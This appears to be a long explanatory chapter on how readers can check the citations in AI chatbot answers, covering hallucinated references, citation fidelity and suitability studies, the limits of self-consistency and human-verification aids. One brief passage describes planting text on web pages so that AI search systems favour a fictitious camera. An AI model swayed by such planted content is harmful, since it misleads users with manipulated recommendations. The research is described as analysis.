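A model with the right tool can check links before the reader sees them. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program, urlhealth, that requests an address and returns one of four labels. "Live" means the page loaded. If the request returns a 404 error, the label is "dead" when an archived copy exists and "likely hallucinated" when none does. Every other result is "unknown". The three newer models answered 435 of the experts' questions with access to the program, and could replace or drop bad links before giving a final answer.

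The researchers report that failed links fell below 1% for all three models. The table compares their figures with the failure rates on the full set of questions and with the sum of the "dead" and "likely hallucinated" links in their detailed results.

| Model | Full set | Before the tool | After, as reported | After, sum of both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.4% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
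| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.5% | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The last two columns should agree but don't. For GPT-5.1, the reported 0.6% matches the "dead" links alone and leaves out another 1.8% that the program labelled "likely hallucinated". The improvement is still large, but GPT-5.1 did not get below 1%.

The first two columns differ partly because the researchers changed the rule. On the full set, they counted almost any error as a failure, whereas urlhealth counts only 404 errors. This could explain why Claude's rate is lower in the second column, but not why the other two are higher, because a narrower rule can't increase the number of failures in the same set of links. The second column covers the first 435 questions that all three models had completed rather than a random sample, so the subjects may have differed. That probably isn't enough to explain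 GPT-5.1's 16.0%, since its rate on the full set was only 13.8% in classical studies, one of its worst fields. The paper gives no explanation, so it is more certain that there was an improvement than how large it was.

Between 10% and 20% of the links in the final answers were "unknown". The researchers sampled unknown links from before the correction and found that 11% were dead. If the share was the same after the correction, these dead links would add one or two percentage points to each model's failure rate.

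In a preliminary test, a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had access to the tool and went through as many as 14 rounds of correction, but still had a failure rate of 7.5%, with 48 invented links in its final answers. It called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. The tool only identifies bad links, so the model has to remove them or search for replacements. Rao and colleagues attribute the failure to GPT-5 nano's weaker ability to use tools, since GPT-5.1 did much better with the same set-up.

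### Invented references

References to books and papers often come without links, and models invent these much more often than references with links. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 papers in each of 40 areas of computer science. They searched for the titles of 331,809 references from the replies and found that 50.3% of the references were invalid. The rate was 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

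The researchers checked 400 of the references that their software had rejected and found that the software was right about 392. But it compared only titles, so it accepted references that had a real title and the wrong authors. Requests for long lists may also produce more invented references than questions that need one or two sources. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a reader will encounter an invented reference.

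References with recent dates deserve more suspicion than older ones. Of the references dated 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Recent papers are less likely to appear in a model's training text, so a model working from memory has little information about them. Famous papers tended to recur when the researchers repeated a request, and these references were usually real.

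Turning on web search and telling the models to reason step by step had no consistent effect. However, the models may not have searched every time, and the researchers changed both settings at once.

Medical references have similar problems. In an audit published in BMJ Open, Tiller and colleagues (2026) tested the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek available in February 2025. They asked about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, with questions designed to push the chatbots towards misinformation. They also requested lists of ten scientific references. According to ScienceAlert, none of the 25 lists was fully accurate, and the errors ranged from wrong authors and broken links to papers that didn't exist. The median completeness score was 40%. Real papers with missing or wrong details also lost points, so this doesn't mean that 60% of the references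 were invented.

Later models still invent medical references. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* covers 300 references on intensive care for brain injuries and related conditions. Of these, 8% of DeepSeek-V3's were entirely made up, as were 27% of GPT-5.3's and 50% of Grok-4's. Counting smaller errors as well, 69% of GPT-5.3's references were faulty, so many of the faulty ones were to real papers that a reader could still have found. Results also depend heavily on the question. In *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, 27 of ChatGPT's 30 references on the toxicity of aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, were to real papers, as were all 30 of Grok's.

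Readers should not ask a chatbot to do this checking. Xu and colleagues gave the 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked whether each was valid. Even with web search, the models were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The best result was 56%, from a model that rejected all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones. The references came from the researchers' study of published papers and may have been unusually hard to judge.

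Even a reference listed in a published paper's bibliography may not exist. The 739 invalid references that Xu and colleagues found were in papers that had passed peer review. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. Some of these errors have nothing to do with AI. People can also spread an invented reference by copying it, and 41.5% of authors in the researchers' survey admitted pasting reference entries into their papers without checking them.

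## Whether the source supports the claim and suits the question

After finding the right page, the reader still has to compare it with the claim. An answer can cite a real, relevant page but change a detail or leave out a condition. Comparing one claim at a time is easiest, because a single sentence often contains several.

Suppose someone asks whether their 67-year-old mother can travel free on her city's buses. The example is invented. The chatbot replies: "Since April 2026, residents aged 65 and over have travelled free on all city buses, which saves the average passenger $340 a year." It links to the transport authority's page, which contains this passage:

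> From 1 April 2026, residents aged 65 and over can travel free on city buses after 9:30 am on weekdays and all day at weekends. Airport services are not included. We estimate that regular passengers could save up to $340 a year.

For each claim, the reader finds the matching words on the page and compares the subject, number, date, scope and qualifiers.

| Claim in the answer | What agrees | What differs |
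|---|---|---|
| Residents aged 65 and over travel free | Subject and age | The answer drops the condition about weekday mornings |
| The scheme began in April 2026 | Date | Nothing |
| It covers all city buses | City buses in general | Scope: the page excludes airport services |
| The average passenger saves $340 a year | Number | Subject and qualifier: the page has "regular passengers" and "up to" |

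A reader who searched the page for "65" and "$340" would find both and might check no further. The mother would then have to pay on the 8 am bus.

### When the words are not on the page

Searching a page for a number or name from the answer is the quickest way to find the relevant passage, but a failed search doesn't prove that the page lacks support. The page may use different words, or the AI may have calculated the number from other figures on the page.

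Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give an example of this difficulty in *Verified Misguidance*, although they draw a different lesson from it. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 in the United States did not die, and cited an archived page from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The researchers searched the page for "99.4%" and three other phrases from the sentence and found none of them. They treated the claim as fabricated and the source as good.

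But the page estimates 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, which is a death rate of 0.63%, so 99.4% survived. The sentence also said that counting only deaths was too narrow a standard, an opinion that came from GPT-5 rather than the CDC. A reader who checked the two claims separately would find that the page supports the number but not the opinion.

### Citation recall and citation precision

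Researchers who make these comparisons for many answers usually report citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

An answer can have high citation precision and low citation recall, or the reverse. Suppose an answer makes ten statements and gives only four of them a citation, and each citation supports its statement. Precision is 4 out of 4, or 100%, but recall is 4 out of 10, or 40%, because the other six statements have no source. Suppose another answer gives each of its ten statements three links, only one of which supports it. Recall is 100%, but precision is 10 out of 30, or 33%. A reader opening the links in random order would need to open two per statement, on average, to find the one that supports it.

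The best-known early figures come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), in which Liu, Zhang and Liang tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the statement beside them (precision), according to Martinez's *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how AI answers choose and use web pages. The products have changed a great deal since the study, so these results are a historical baseline.

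### A test of 761,495 citations

Seo and colleagues ran a far larger test in March and April 2026, using 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities, on subjects including medicine, law, personal finance, programming and bicycle repair. They chose communities where good answers need expertise and where companies have a reason to influence what people believe, so good sources were probably harder to find than for everyday questions.

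Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity answered every question with web search available. The researchers then downloaded the cited pages and paired each page with the text that cited it, usually one or two sentences. After they removed unusable cases, 761,495 pairs remained. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, compared the text with the page and assigned one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of citations |
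|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The page contains a weaker or narrower version of the claim | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page reaches the opposite conclusion | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has related content, but not for this claim | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The claim is not on the page | 24.5% |

The paper's main figure, a fidelity failure rate of 30.6%, covers only the last two labels. The paper leaves out the other faults because in those cases the page contains the claim in some form. The answer about free bus travel would probably count as amplified, so it would not add to the failure rate even though it could cost the passenger a fare. Leaving out contradictions is stranger. A reader who wants to know whether the page backs up the answer should count all four faults, which come to 38.8%.

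The 30.6% figure is most comparable to the quarter of citations that failed in the 2023 study. The difference between them doesn't show that citations have become worse, because the questions, products and judging methods were different.

### Why 30.6% is uncertain

The judging model's errors affect the result. On a sample of 200 citations, its label matched the majority view of three people 90.5% of the time. The researchers also told it to judge the main claim and ignore incidental details, which makes it more lenient than a reader who checks every claim in a sentence.

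The researchers retrieved only 58.3% of the distinct pages the models had cited, which accounted for 63.2% of all citations. Many of the other pages blocked automated visits or were PDFs. Nobody knows how often the missing pages supported the claims they were cited for.

The downloaded text may also differ from what the model received. The researchers collected the pages separately, kept at most 50,000 characters of each, and used software to extract the main text. If the software missed the relevant passage, a good citation would look fabricated.

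This may have happened in one of the paper's examples. Grok 4.1 Fast described the layers of YOLO v1, a neural network that detects objects in images, and cited a tutorial about it. The researchers accept that the description was correct but say the tutorial did not contain it. Their copy was about 10,000 characters long and did not include the word "convolutional". That is odd for a tutorial on a network made mostly of convolutional layers, so the copy may have been incomplete.

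Seo and colleagues call their failure rates conservative lower bounds, mainly because forums and blogs were the hardest pages to download. That reasoning applies more to the quality of the sources than to whether they support the claims. Incomplete copies of pages raise the fidelity failure rate, so the true rate could be lower than 30.6%.

### Why another study found 11%

Martinez also describes a 2026 study, separate from *GhostCite*, with a much lower figure. The survey cites it as Xu et al., who examined AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. They broke the summaries into 98,020 individual claims and classed about 11% as insufficiently supported.

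The two studies counted different things. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and gives two links for each, one that supports the claim and one that is only on the same topic. Half of the citations fail, but none of the claims do if support from either page is enough. Splitting sentences into separate claims can also lower the failure rate. If one of the four claims in a sentence lacks support, a strict judge might reject the whole sentence, but counting each claim separately would give a failure rate of 25%.

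The judges also differed. In a sample that people checked, the automated verifier used by Xu et al. was right 95.6% of the time, but an error rate of 4.4% is still large beside a finding of 11%. The verifier also had trouble with videos and social media pages that it couldn't access. Using several judges can show how much the results depend on the judge. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, a 2026 audit of answers that cite videos, includes verdicts from three judges on each of 11,943 claim-video pairs, along with human labels for 203 claims.

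The questions probably matter at least as much. Xu et al. used searches that were trending on Google, and an AI Overview appeared for only 13.7% of them, so Google's software could leave out an AI answer where it would have done badly. The models in the larger test had to respond to every Stack Exchange question. Trending searches probably also have plenty of recent coverage to cite, unlike a question about pricing volatility futures.

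An October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC compared news answers using a larger unit, the whole answer. It found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers, and the similarity to the 30.6% figure is a coincidence. An answer can count towards the 31% because of one bad citation among several or because of a missing source, which a study of existing citations doesn't count.

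Based on these studies, roughly one in ten to four in ten citations or claims may lack proper support, depending on the product, the question and how strict the comparison is.

### Whether the page is a suitable source

A page can fully support an answer and still be a poor source. In one case from Seo and colleagues, someone asked why they should avoid exercise after giving blood. Claude Haiku 4.5 cited a fitness app's blog, which warned of dizziness, fatigue and bruising. The blog supported the answer, but a blood donation service or a medical source would have been a better source.

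The researchers scored suitability with a grid that combines a page's subject with its type of publisher. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 is a failure. Panels of ten specialists per subject rated the combinations, and their average never differed from the researchers' score by two points or more. Four of the ten subjects are shown here:

| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
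|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In this grid, forums are the best kind of source for programming, because other developers test the solutions there, but among the worst for medicine. Overall, 27.1% of citations failed. The rate was 38.3% for pages about medicine, law and finance and 21.1% for other subjects. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of all citations, companies 21.1%, official bodies 17.5% and research papers 8.8%.

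The grid is a rough guide, because it does not account for who wrote the page or whether it is correct. A careful blog post by a kidney specialist gets 1, and an outdated leaflet from a health ministry gets 5. The score also depends on the subject of the page rather than the subject of the question, so a cooking blog would get 4 even if the model cited it in an answer about drug doses.

A separate measure compared the page's purpose with what the person wanted. A page that exists to sell something scores 1 if the person wants a fact or an explanation, but 3 if they want to compare products, since a list of features might help. Only 5.1% of citations failed this test, and the judging model classed 2.5% of pages as promotional. Companies publish far more than 2.5% of the pages, but most of their pages inform or instruct rather than openly advertise. The fitness app's blog post received the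 top score.

A commercial interest may therefore not be visible on the page. Suppose an answer recommends a mattress and accurately quotes a review site, and the mattress maker owns the site. The citation supports the claim, but most readers would want to know about the owner before they relied on it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose rules for auditing such omissions. Before deciding whether an answer left out something important, an auditor needs evidence on four points:

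- a relationship exists between the source and the subject;
- the answer used the source's claim;
- the relationship matters to how a reader would interpret the claim;
- the answer did or did not disclose it.

If evidence on any point is missing, the auditor leaves the case unresolved rather than assuming that the source is independent. The same caution makes sense for a reader who finds no ownership details on a review site. The researchers have tested their rules only on artificial records, so their work doesn't show how common the problem is.

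### Good support from weak sources

The models in *Verified Misguidance* that did well on fidelity tended to do badly on suitability, and the reverse. The averages for each company were:

| Company | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% |

GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official bodies and 5.3% from blogs and social media. The two Claude models took about 12% from official bodies and about a third from blogs and social media. Seo and colleagues think the search systems behind the models account for much of this difference. A blog may also be easier to cite faithfully, because it often states a conclusion in a sentence that a model can repeat. An official page, like the CDC's, may contain only a table that the model has to interpret.

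Anthropic's fidelity figure needs particular caution. The researchers checked text from the "cited_text" field in Anthropic's developer interface. If that field held passages that Anthropic's software extracts from the source, the judging model was comparing pages with quotations from the same pages, a test almost any system would pass. The blood donation example fits this explanation, since the checked sentence is nearly identical to one on the fitness blog.

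For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers used the last two sentences before each citation marker. If the marker applied only to the second sentence, the first could make a good citation look bad. The fidelity column therefore reflects differences in method as well as differences between the products.

The pattern doesn't depend on Claude alone. Among the other eight models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had the lowest rates of suitability failure and two of the three highest rates of fidelity failure. But models from the same company gave similar results, so the evidence for a trade-off comes from five companies rather than ten independent models. Google's models were no better than average on either measure, so doing poorly on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

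Larger models were not clearly better at citing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by less than two points on both measures. Perplexity's reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, had a fidelity failure rate of 18.0%, against 34.1% for its standard model, but the reasoning and standard versions of Grok had about the same rate. Neither company's reasoning model chose noticeably more suitable sources than its standard version.

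Most of the variation in citation quality is between citations from the same model, so a reader has to judge each one separately. In the paper, the choice of model accounted for only about 9% of the variation in fidelity among individual citations and 4% of the variation in suitability. The abstract attributes 88–96% of the variance in citation quality to the provider, but this refers only to differences between models, so a reader can't judge a citation by the brand of the chatbot.

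Even a fairly low failure rate leaves many answers with at least one bad citation. For Perplexity's reasoning model, 18.0% of citations failed on fidelity, but 56.4% of the answers with citations had at least one such failure. The share of answers with at least one failure of fidelity, suitability or purpose ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast.

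The paper's abstract says that up to 96% of users encounter a misleading citation, but its introduction says up to 90%. The results support 96% as the maximum, and four of the ten models were at 94% or above. However, the figure is a percentage of answers, because the study had no users. It also includes answers whose only fault was linking to a blog on a subject where the grid requires a better source, so "misleading" is too strong for many of them.

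### Pages written to attract citations

Models may choose weak sources partly because they respond to features that have little to do with quality. Martinez describes experiments by Wan and colleagues (2024) in which models given conflicting sources strongly favored pages that addressed the question directly, often over pages with signs of credibility such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

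Publishers can rewrite a page so that an AI answer draws on it more. In an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), a model answered questions using five web pages, and the researchers rewrote one page at a time. Adding quotations raised the page's average share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%. This measure gave more weight to text near the beginning of the answer. The researchers did not strictly require the added material to be true. The result applies only to pages the model has already been given, and later work suggests that such rewriting is unreliable. Puerto and colleagues (2025) tried 54 combinations of method and subject, and only three produced a significant gain.

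Deliberate manipulation can have larger effects. Nestaas and colleagues (2025) planted text designed to make AI systems prefer a fictitious camera, and one system then recommended it 59.4% of the time, up from 34.0%. The developers have since changed their products, so the same text might not work now. Still, a page's prominence in an answer isn't a reliable sign that the page is trustworthy.

### Pages written by AI

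Some of the pages that AI answers cite were themselves written by a language model. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) submitted 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They extracted text from 19,154 of the 26,266 different pages cited in the answers. Pangram, a commercial detector, classed about 16% of these 19,154 pages as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was more than a quarter for pages cited by Copilot and about 7% for those cited by ChatGPT.

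The figure depends on the accuracy of the detector, Pangram. The researchers first tested it on 200 texts written by people before 2022 and 200 they had generated themselves with recent models, and it identified all of them correctly. They then tested it on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had reported as publishing AI-generated news. Pangram missed 33 of them, or 31.4%, assuming that all the articles were AI-generated.

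If the detector missed the same proportion of cited pages and never flagged human writing as AI-generated, the true share would be about 23% (16 divided by 0.686). This correction is rough because the miss rate comes from a small sample of news articles. The detector may also wrongly flag human writing on kinds of pages that the first test didn't include. Pangram flagged pages on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, but it can't show whether the authors generated the text with AI or used AI to tidy up their English.

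Readers will rarely be able to tell from the page whether AI was used. The researchers looked at 200 of the flagged pages and found none that disclosed the use of AI. Readers also cannot solve the problem by avoiding a few known sites, since the 25 most frequently cited sites accounted for only 2.9% of the flagged pages. Most came from sites that the chatbots cited much less often.

An AI-generated page may be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the flagged pages were. But it may provide less independent evidence than it seems to. If a travel site's wrong opening date for the Sydney Harbour Bridge came from a language model, a chatbot that cites the site is only repeating another model's mistake. To discover the mistake, the reader would have to look for the travel site's own source, or for a page by someone with direct knowledge, such as the bridge's operator or a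 1932 newspaper.

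## How much to check, and in what order

Comparing a claim with its source takes a minute or two, and a long AI answer can contain dozens of claims, so few readers will check them all. Whether a check is worth making depends on how much the result could change the reader's mind and how much harm a mistake would do.

### How far each signal should move a belief

Readers can compare the signals using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's claims on some subject are right, and the reader then notices something about one of them. All the figures in this table are invented, and each row starts separately from 80%.

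| What the reader finds | How often, for right claims | How often, for wrong claims | New chance that the claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confident phrase | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| A hedge | 5% | 10% | 67% |
| A working link | 90% | 80% | 82% |
| A passage that supports the claim | 70% | 10% | 97% |
| No such passage, after looking | 30% | 90% | 57% |

The calculation is easiest with odds. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. A supporting passage is seven times as common for right claims as for wrong ones (70% divided by 10%), so finding one multiplies the odds by seven. The new odds are 28 to 1, which is 28 chances in 29, or about 97%.

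A confident phrase or a working link hardly matters, because each accompanies wrong claims almost as often as right ones. Finding a supporting passage matters far more, and it is the only favorable sign in the table that requires reading the page. If the reader doesn't find one, the claim is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so they should look elsewhere before rejecting it.

The 97% figure holds only if wrong claims rarely have a supporting passage. On a subject where many websites copy the same mistake, a passage might turn up for 35% of wrong claims, and finding one would raise the chance that the claim is right to only 89%. The result also depends on how often the chatbot is right before any checking. If it gets only 40% of hard questions right, finding a passage raises the chance to 82%, using the table's original figures.

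Signals overlap, so multiplying the odds once for each signal can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the link is dead, which in the example happens with 10% of right claims and 20% of wrong ones. The odds halve to 2 to 1, a 67% chance that the claim is right. The chance stays at 67% when the reader also fails to find a supporting passage, because nobody can find a passage at a dead link. Multiplying the odds by one third for the missing passage would wrongly lower the chance to 40%. Other overlaps are harder to see. A model may hedge because its search found nothing, in which case the hedge and the missing source are partly the same evidence.

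### What a spot check can show

Suppose a reader checks three of the ten citations in an answer. If 30% of citations fail, which is close to the rate Seo and colleagues measured, and failures are independent, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that all three pages support their claims. But there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) that at least one of the ten citations fails.

If failures are independent, finding three good citations doesn't change the odds for the other seven, and the chance that at least one of those seven fails is still 0.92. The reader would have to open nine links to have a 95% chance of finding a failure.

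Bad citations probably cluster to some extent. A model that misreads a page may cite it several times, and an answer on a well-documented subject may have no bad citations at all. If every answer had either only good citations or only bad ones, checking one citation would be enough. Three good results are therefore mildly reassuring. One bad result is more useful, because it proves that the answer has a fault and gives the reader a reason to check more of it.

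### Which claims to check first

Since a few random checks can't clear a whole answer, it makes more sense to choose the claims that matter. Suppose a chatbot advises a driver to appeal against a $120 parking fine. The answer, which is invented, makes four claims:

| Claim | If the claim is wrong | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| The driver has 28 days to appeal | The driver may miss the deadline and have to pay | Check first |
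| A hidden sign is a valid reason to appeal | The appeal has no basis | Check next |
| About half of appeals succeed | The driver may misjudge whether an appeal is worth the effort | Check if there is time |
| The city introduced these fines in 2019 | Nothing changes | Skip |

The order depends on how much harm an error would do and how much of the advice depends on the claim. The chance of an error also matters, but less than a reader might expect. If the deadline has a 5% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost up to $120, the expected loss is up to $6, which easily justifies spending two minutes on the city's website. The year might not be worth checking even if it had a 40% chance of being wrong. Wording is most useful for ordering claims of similar importance, where hedged claims should usually be checked first.

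If a conclusion needs four claims to all be right, each has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is only about 66%. If it needs just one of two such claims, the chance that at least one is right is 99%. It therefore helps to identify the claims that must be right for the conclusion to hold, and to check those.

Readers should check an answer, however confident it sounds, if acting on it could lead to a mistake that nobody can undo. For example, a reader about to take a medicine should compare the dose with the leaflet or ask a pharmacist, even if the chatbot has always been right before. In most other cases, the reader can stop checking once no remaining error would change what they do.

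### Claims without a source

If an important claim has no link, the reader can ask the chatbot for a source, search for one independently, or ask the question again in a new conversation.

Asking for a source is easy, and it may prompt the model to run a search it skipped the first time or to write a reference from memory, which could be invented. If the request repeats the first answer, as in "a source showing that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930", the model may search for pages that mention 1930. Real pages about the bridge's construction do, although the bridge opened in 1932. A neutral request, such as "When did the bridge open? Please link to its operator or to a newspaper from the time", doesn't favor the first answer.

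An independent search is usually the best option, because the result doesn't depend on the model that made the claim. It's better to leave the chatbot's answer out of the search, for example by typing "Sydney Harbour Bridge opening date" without a year. A summary at the top of the results may be an AI answer too, so checking the claim means opening an actual page.

Asking again works better in a new conversation, because in the old one the model is still working from text that includes its first answer. If the question has only one right answer and the two replies differ, at least one is wrong, and the reader knows to look further. The reader learns much less if the replies agree.

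### Why agreement is weak evidence

A model may give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error, defined as a wrong main answer where 15 further answers all meant the same thing. A standard detection method that looks for variation in meaning had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is at best little better than guessing.

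That failure follows almost by definition, since a method that looks for variation can't detect errors that don't vary. The effect of model size is more worrying. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

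Reasoning before answering seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, collecting eight answers to each question. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% in the larger model. Reasoning also made the models more accurate overall, so this isn't a reason to turn it off, but it makes agreement between answers less useful for finding the remaining errors.

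Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement among a model's repeated answers predicts accuracy. Students in a graduate course had models answer difficult science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when at least 80% of its answers agreed, a gain of only about four points. When the students told the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, its accuracy was 58% overall and 72% with strong agreement. The questions were multiple-choice and unusually hard, and the students wrote their own prompts, so the exact figures won't carry over to everyday questions.

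More repeats don't necessarily help. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a second answer matches the first for 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. One match raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 89%. Doubling the odds again for a second match and again for a third would give 97%. But if every answer that repeats once goes on repeating, the chance stays at 89%.

Checking an answer with another company's model is better than asking the same model again. Tan and colleagues looked at questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. But different models' mistakes are not fully independent. In an exploratory test, Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Two models may have learned from the same inaccurate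 web pages.

### How sources change between runs

Asking an AI the same question again, even minutes later, often produces different sources. Researchers usually measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources two answers share divided by the number of different sources they cite in total. If two answers cite six websites each and share three, they cite nine different sites in total, so the index is 3/9, or 0.33.

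Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same questions about bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins to three AI search products on nine consecutive days. The median overlap between the websites cited in two answers was about 0.3 for Gemini, between 0.33 and 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT, and 0.5 for Perplexity. Two Gemini answers almost never cited exactly the same sites. Overlap for exact pages would be lower, since two answers can cite different pages on the same site.

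The sources cited in AI answers also vary over time. Martinez describes a study by Kirsten and colleagues in which Google's AI Overviews had 18% of their cited pages in common after two months, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results.

Long research reports may vary the most. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity request ten times. A typical report cited 79 different web addresses, and the median overlap between two reports was just over 0.01, or about two shared addresses. The people, organisations and products mentioned in the reports overlapped more, at 0.12. This was a single broad request that many pages could have served as sources for, so a narrow factual question might give steadier results.

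Different products share even fewer pages. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the pages that two AI search products cited for the same prompt. On average, about 2% of the pages in the shorter list also appeared in the longer one.

The earlier answer may still be right when a chatbot cites new sources, because thousands of pages give the bridge's opening date. The new sources can even help, since two pages that support a claim are better evidence than one, provided they didn't copy it from the same place. But a reader who expects to need a source later should save its address and the relevant passage, because repeating the question will probably bring up other pages. A colleague who asks the same chatbot may not see that source either.

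The content of answers also varies, and differences in their sources explain little of this variation. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 prompts that called for a list, repeating each one 50 times per product and country. Two answers to the same prompt put a different item first 32% of the time. Answers that cited more of the same websites were only slightly more alike. This fits with models sometimes answering from memory, but random variation in the writing could produce the same result.

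One prompt in that study asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every answer, while Perplexity named the same three other sports all 100 times. A reader who used only one of these products would have seen complete agreement without learning that another product disagreed. Both lists could be correct, since the state may well have more than three folk sports, but repetition alone could not have shown that.

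### Aids to checking

Some products try to save readers time by showing the relevant passages or having a second AI check the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these aids in an experiment with 162 people, who judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from three articles about endangered animals. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation from a second AI.

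| Measure | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted as right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

People with the AI explanation missed more than half of the errors, even though the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. They scored well overall because they accepted nearly all the right answers, and most answers were right. Overall accuracy therefore makes the AI explanation look like a better way to save time than it is. The estimates of errors caught, in the last row, are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. If half of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy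 with the AI explanation would have been about 69%, compared with 82% in both other groups.

People who used the passages also rejected more of the right answers, about 16% by the same calculation, compared with 9% for people with the whole article. An exploratory analysis suggests that the choice of aid matters little for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with the AI explanation. Three paragraphs may leave out part of what a summary covers.

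The test was somewhat unfair to the AI explanation because the researchers had instructed the second AI to justify even wrong answers, though it sometimes objected anyway. A model with neutral instructions would probably mislead people less often, though people might follow its mistakes just as readily.

An earlier experiment found the same weakness when the AI gave its own verdict. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim, some saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and some saw ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim was true. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

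| What people saw | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 minutes with the paragraphs, and their overall accuracy was the same. But when the explanation was wrong, people followed it 65% of the time and did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on those claims as on the rest, so they don't seem to have noticed a problem.

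Si and colleagues tried two remedies. One showed ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim side by side, and the other showed the explanation together with the paragraphs. Both reduced people's reliance on wrong explanations, but people were no more accurate overall than with the paragraphs alone. Each group had only 16 people, and the model was GPT-3.5. A newer model would be wrong less often, which would raise the average benefit but might also make people less watchful.

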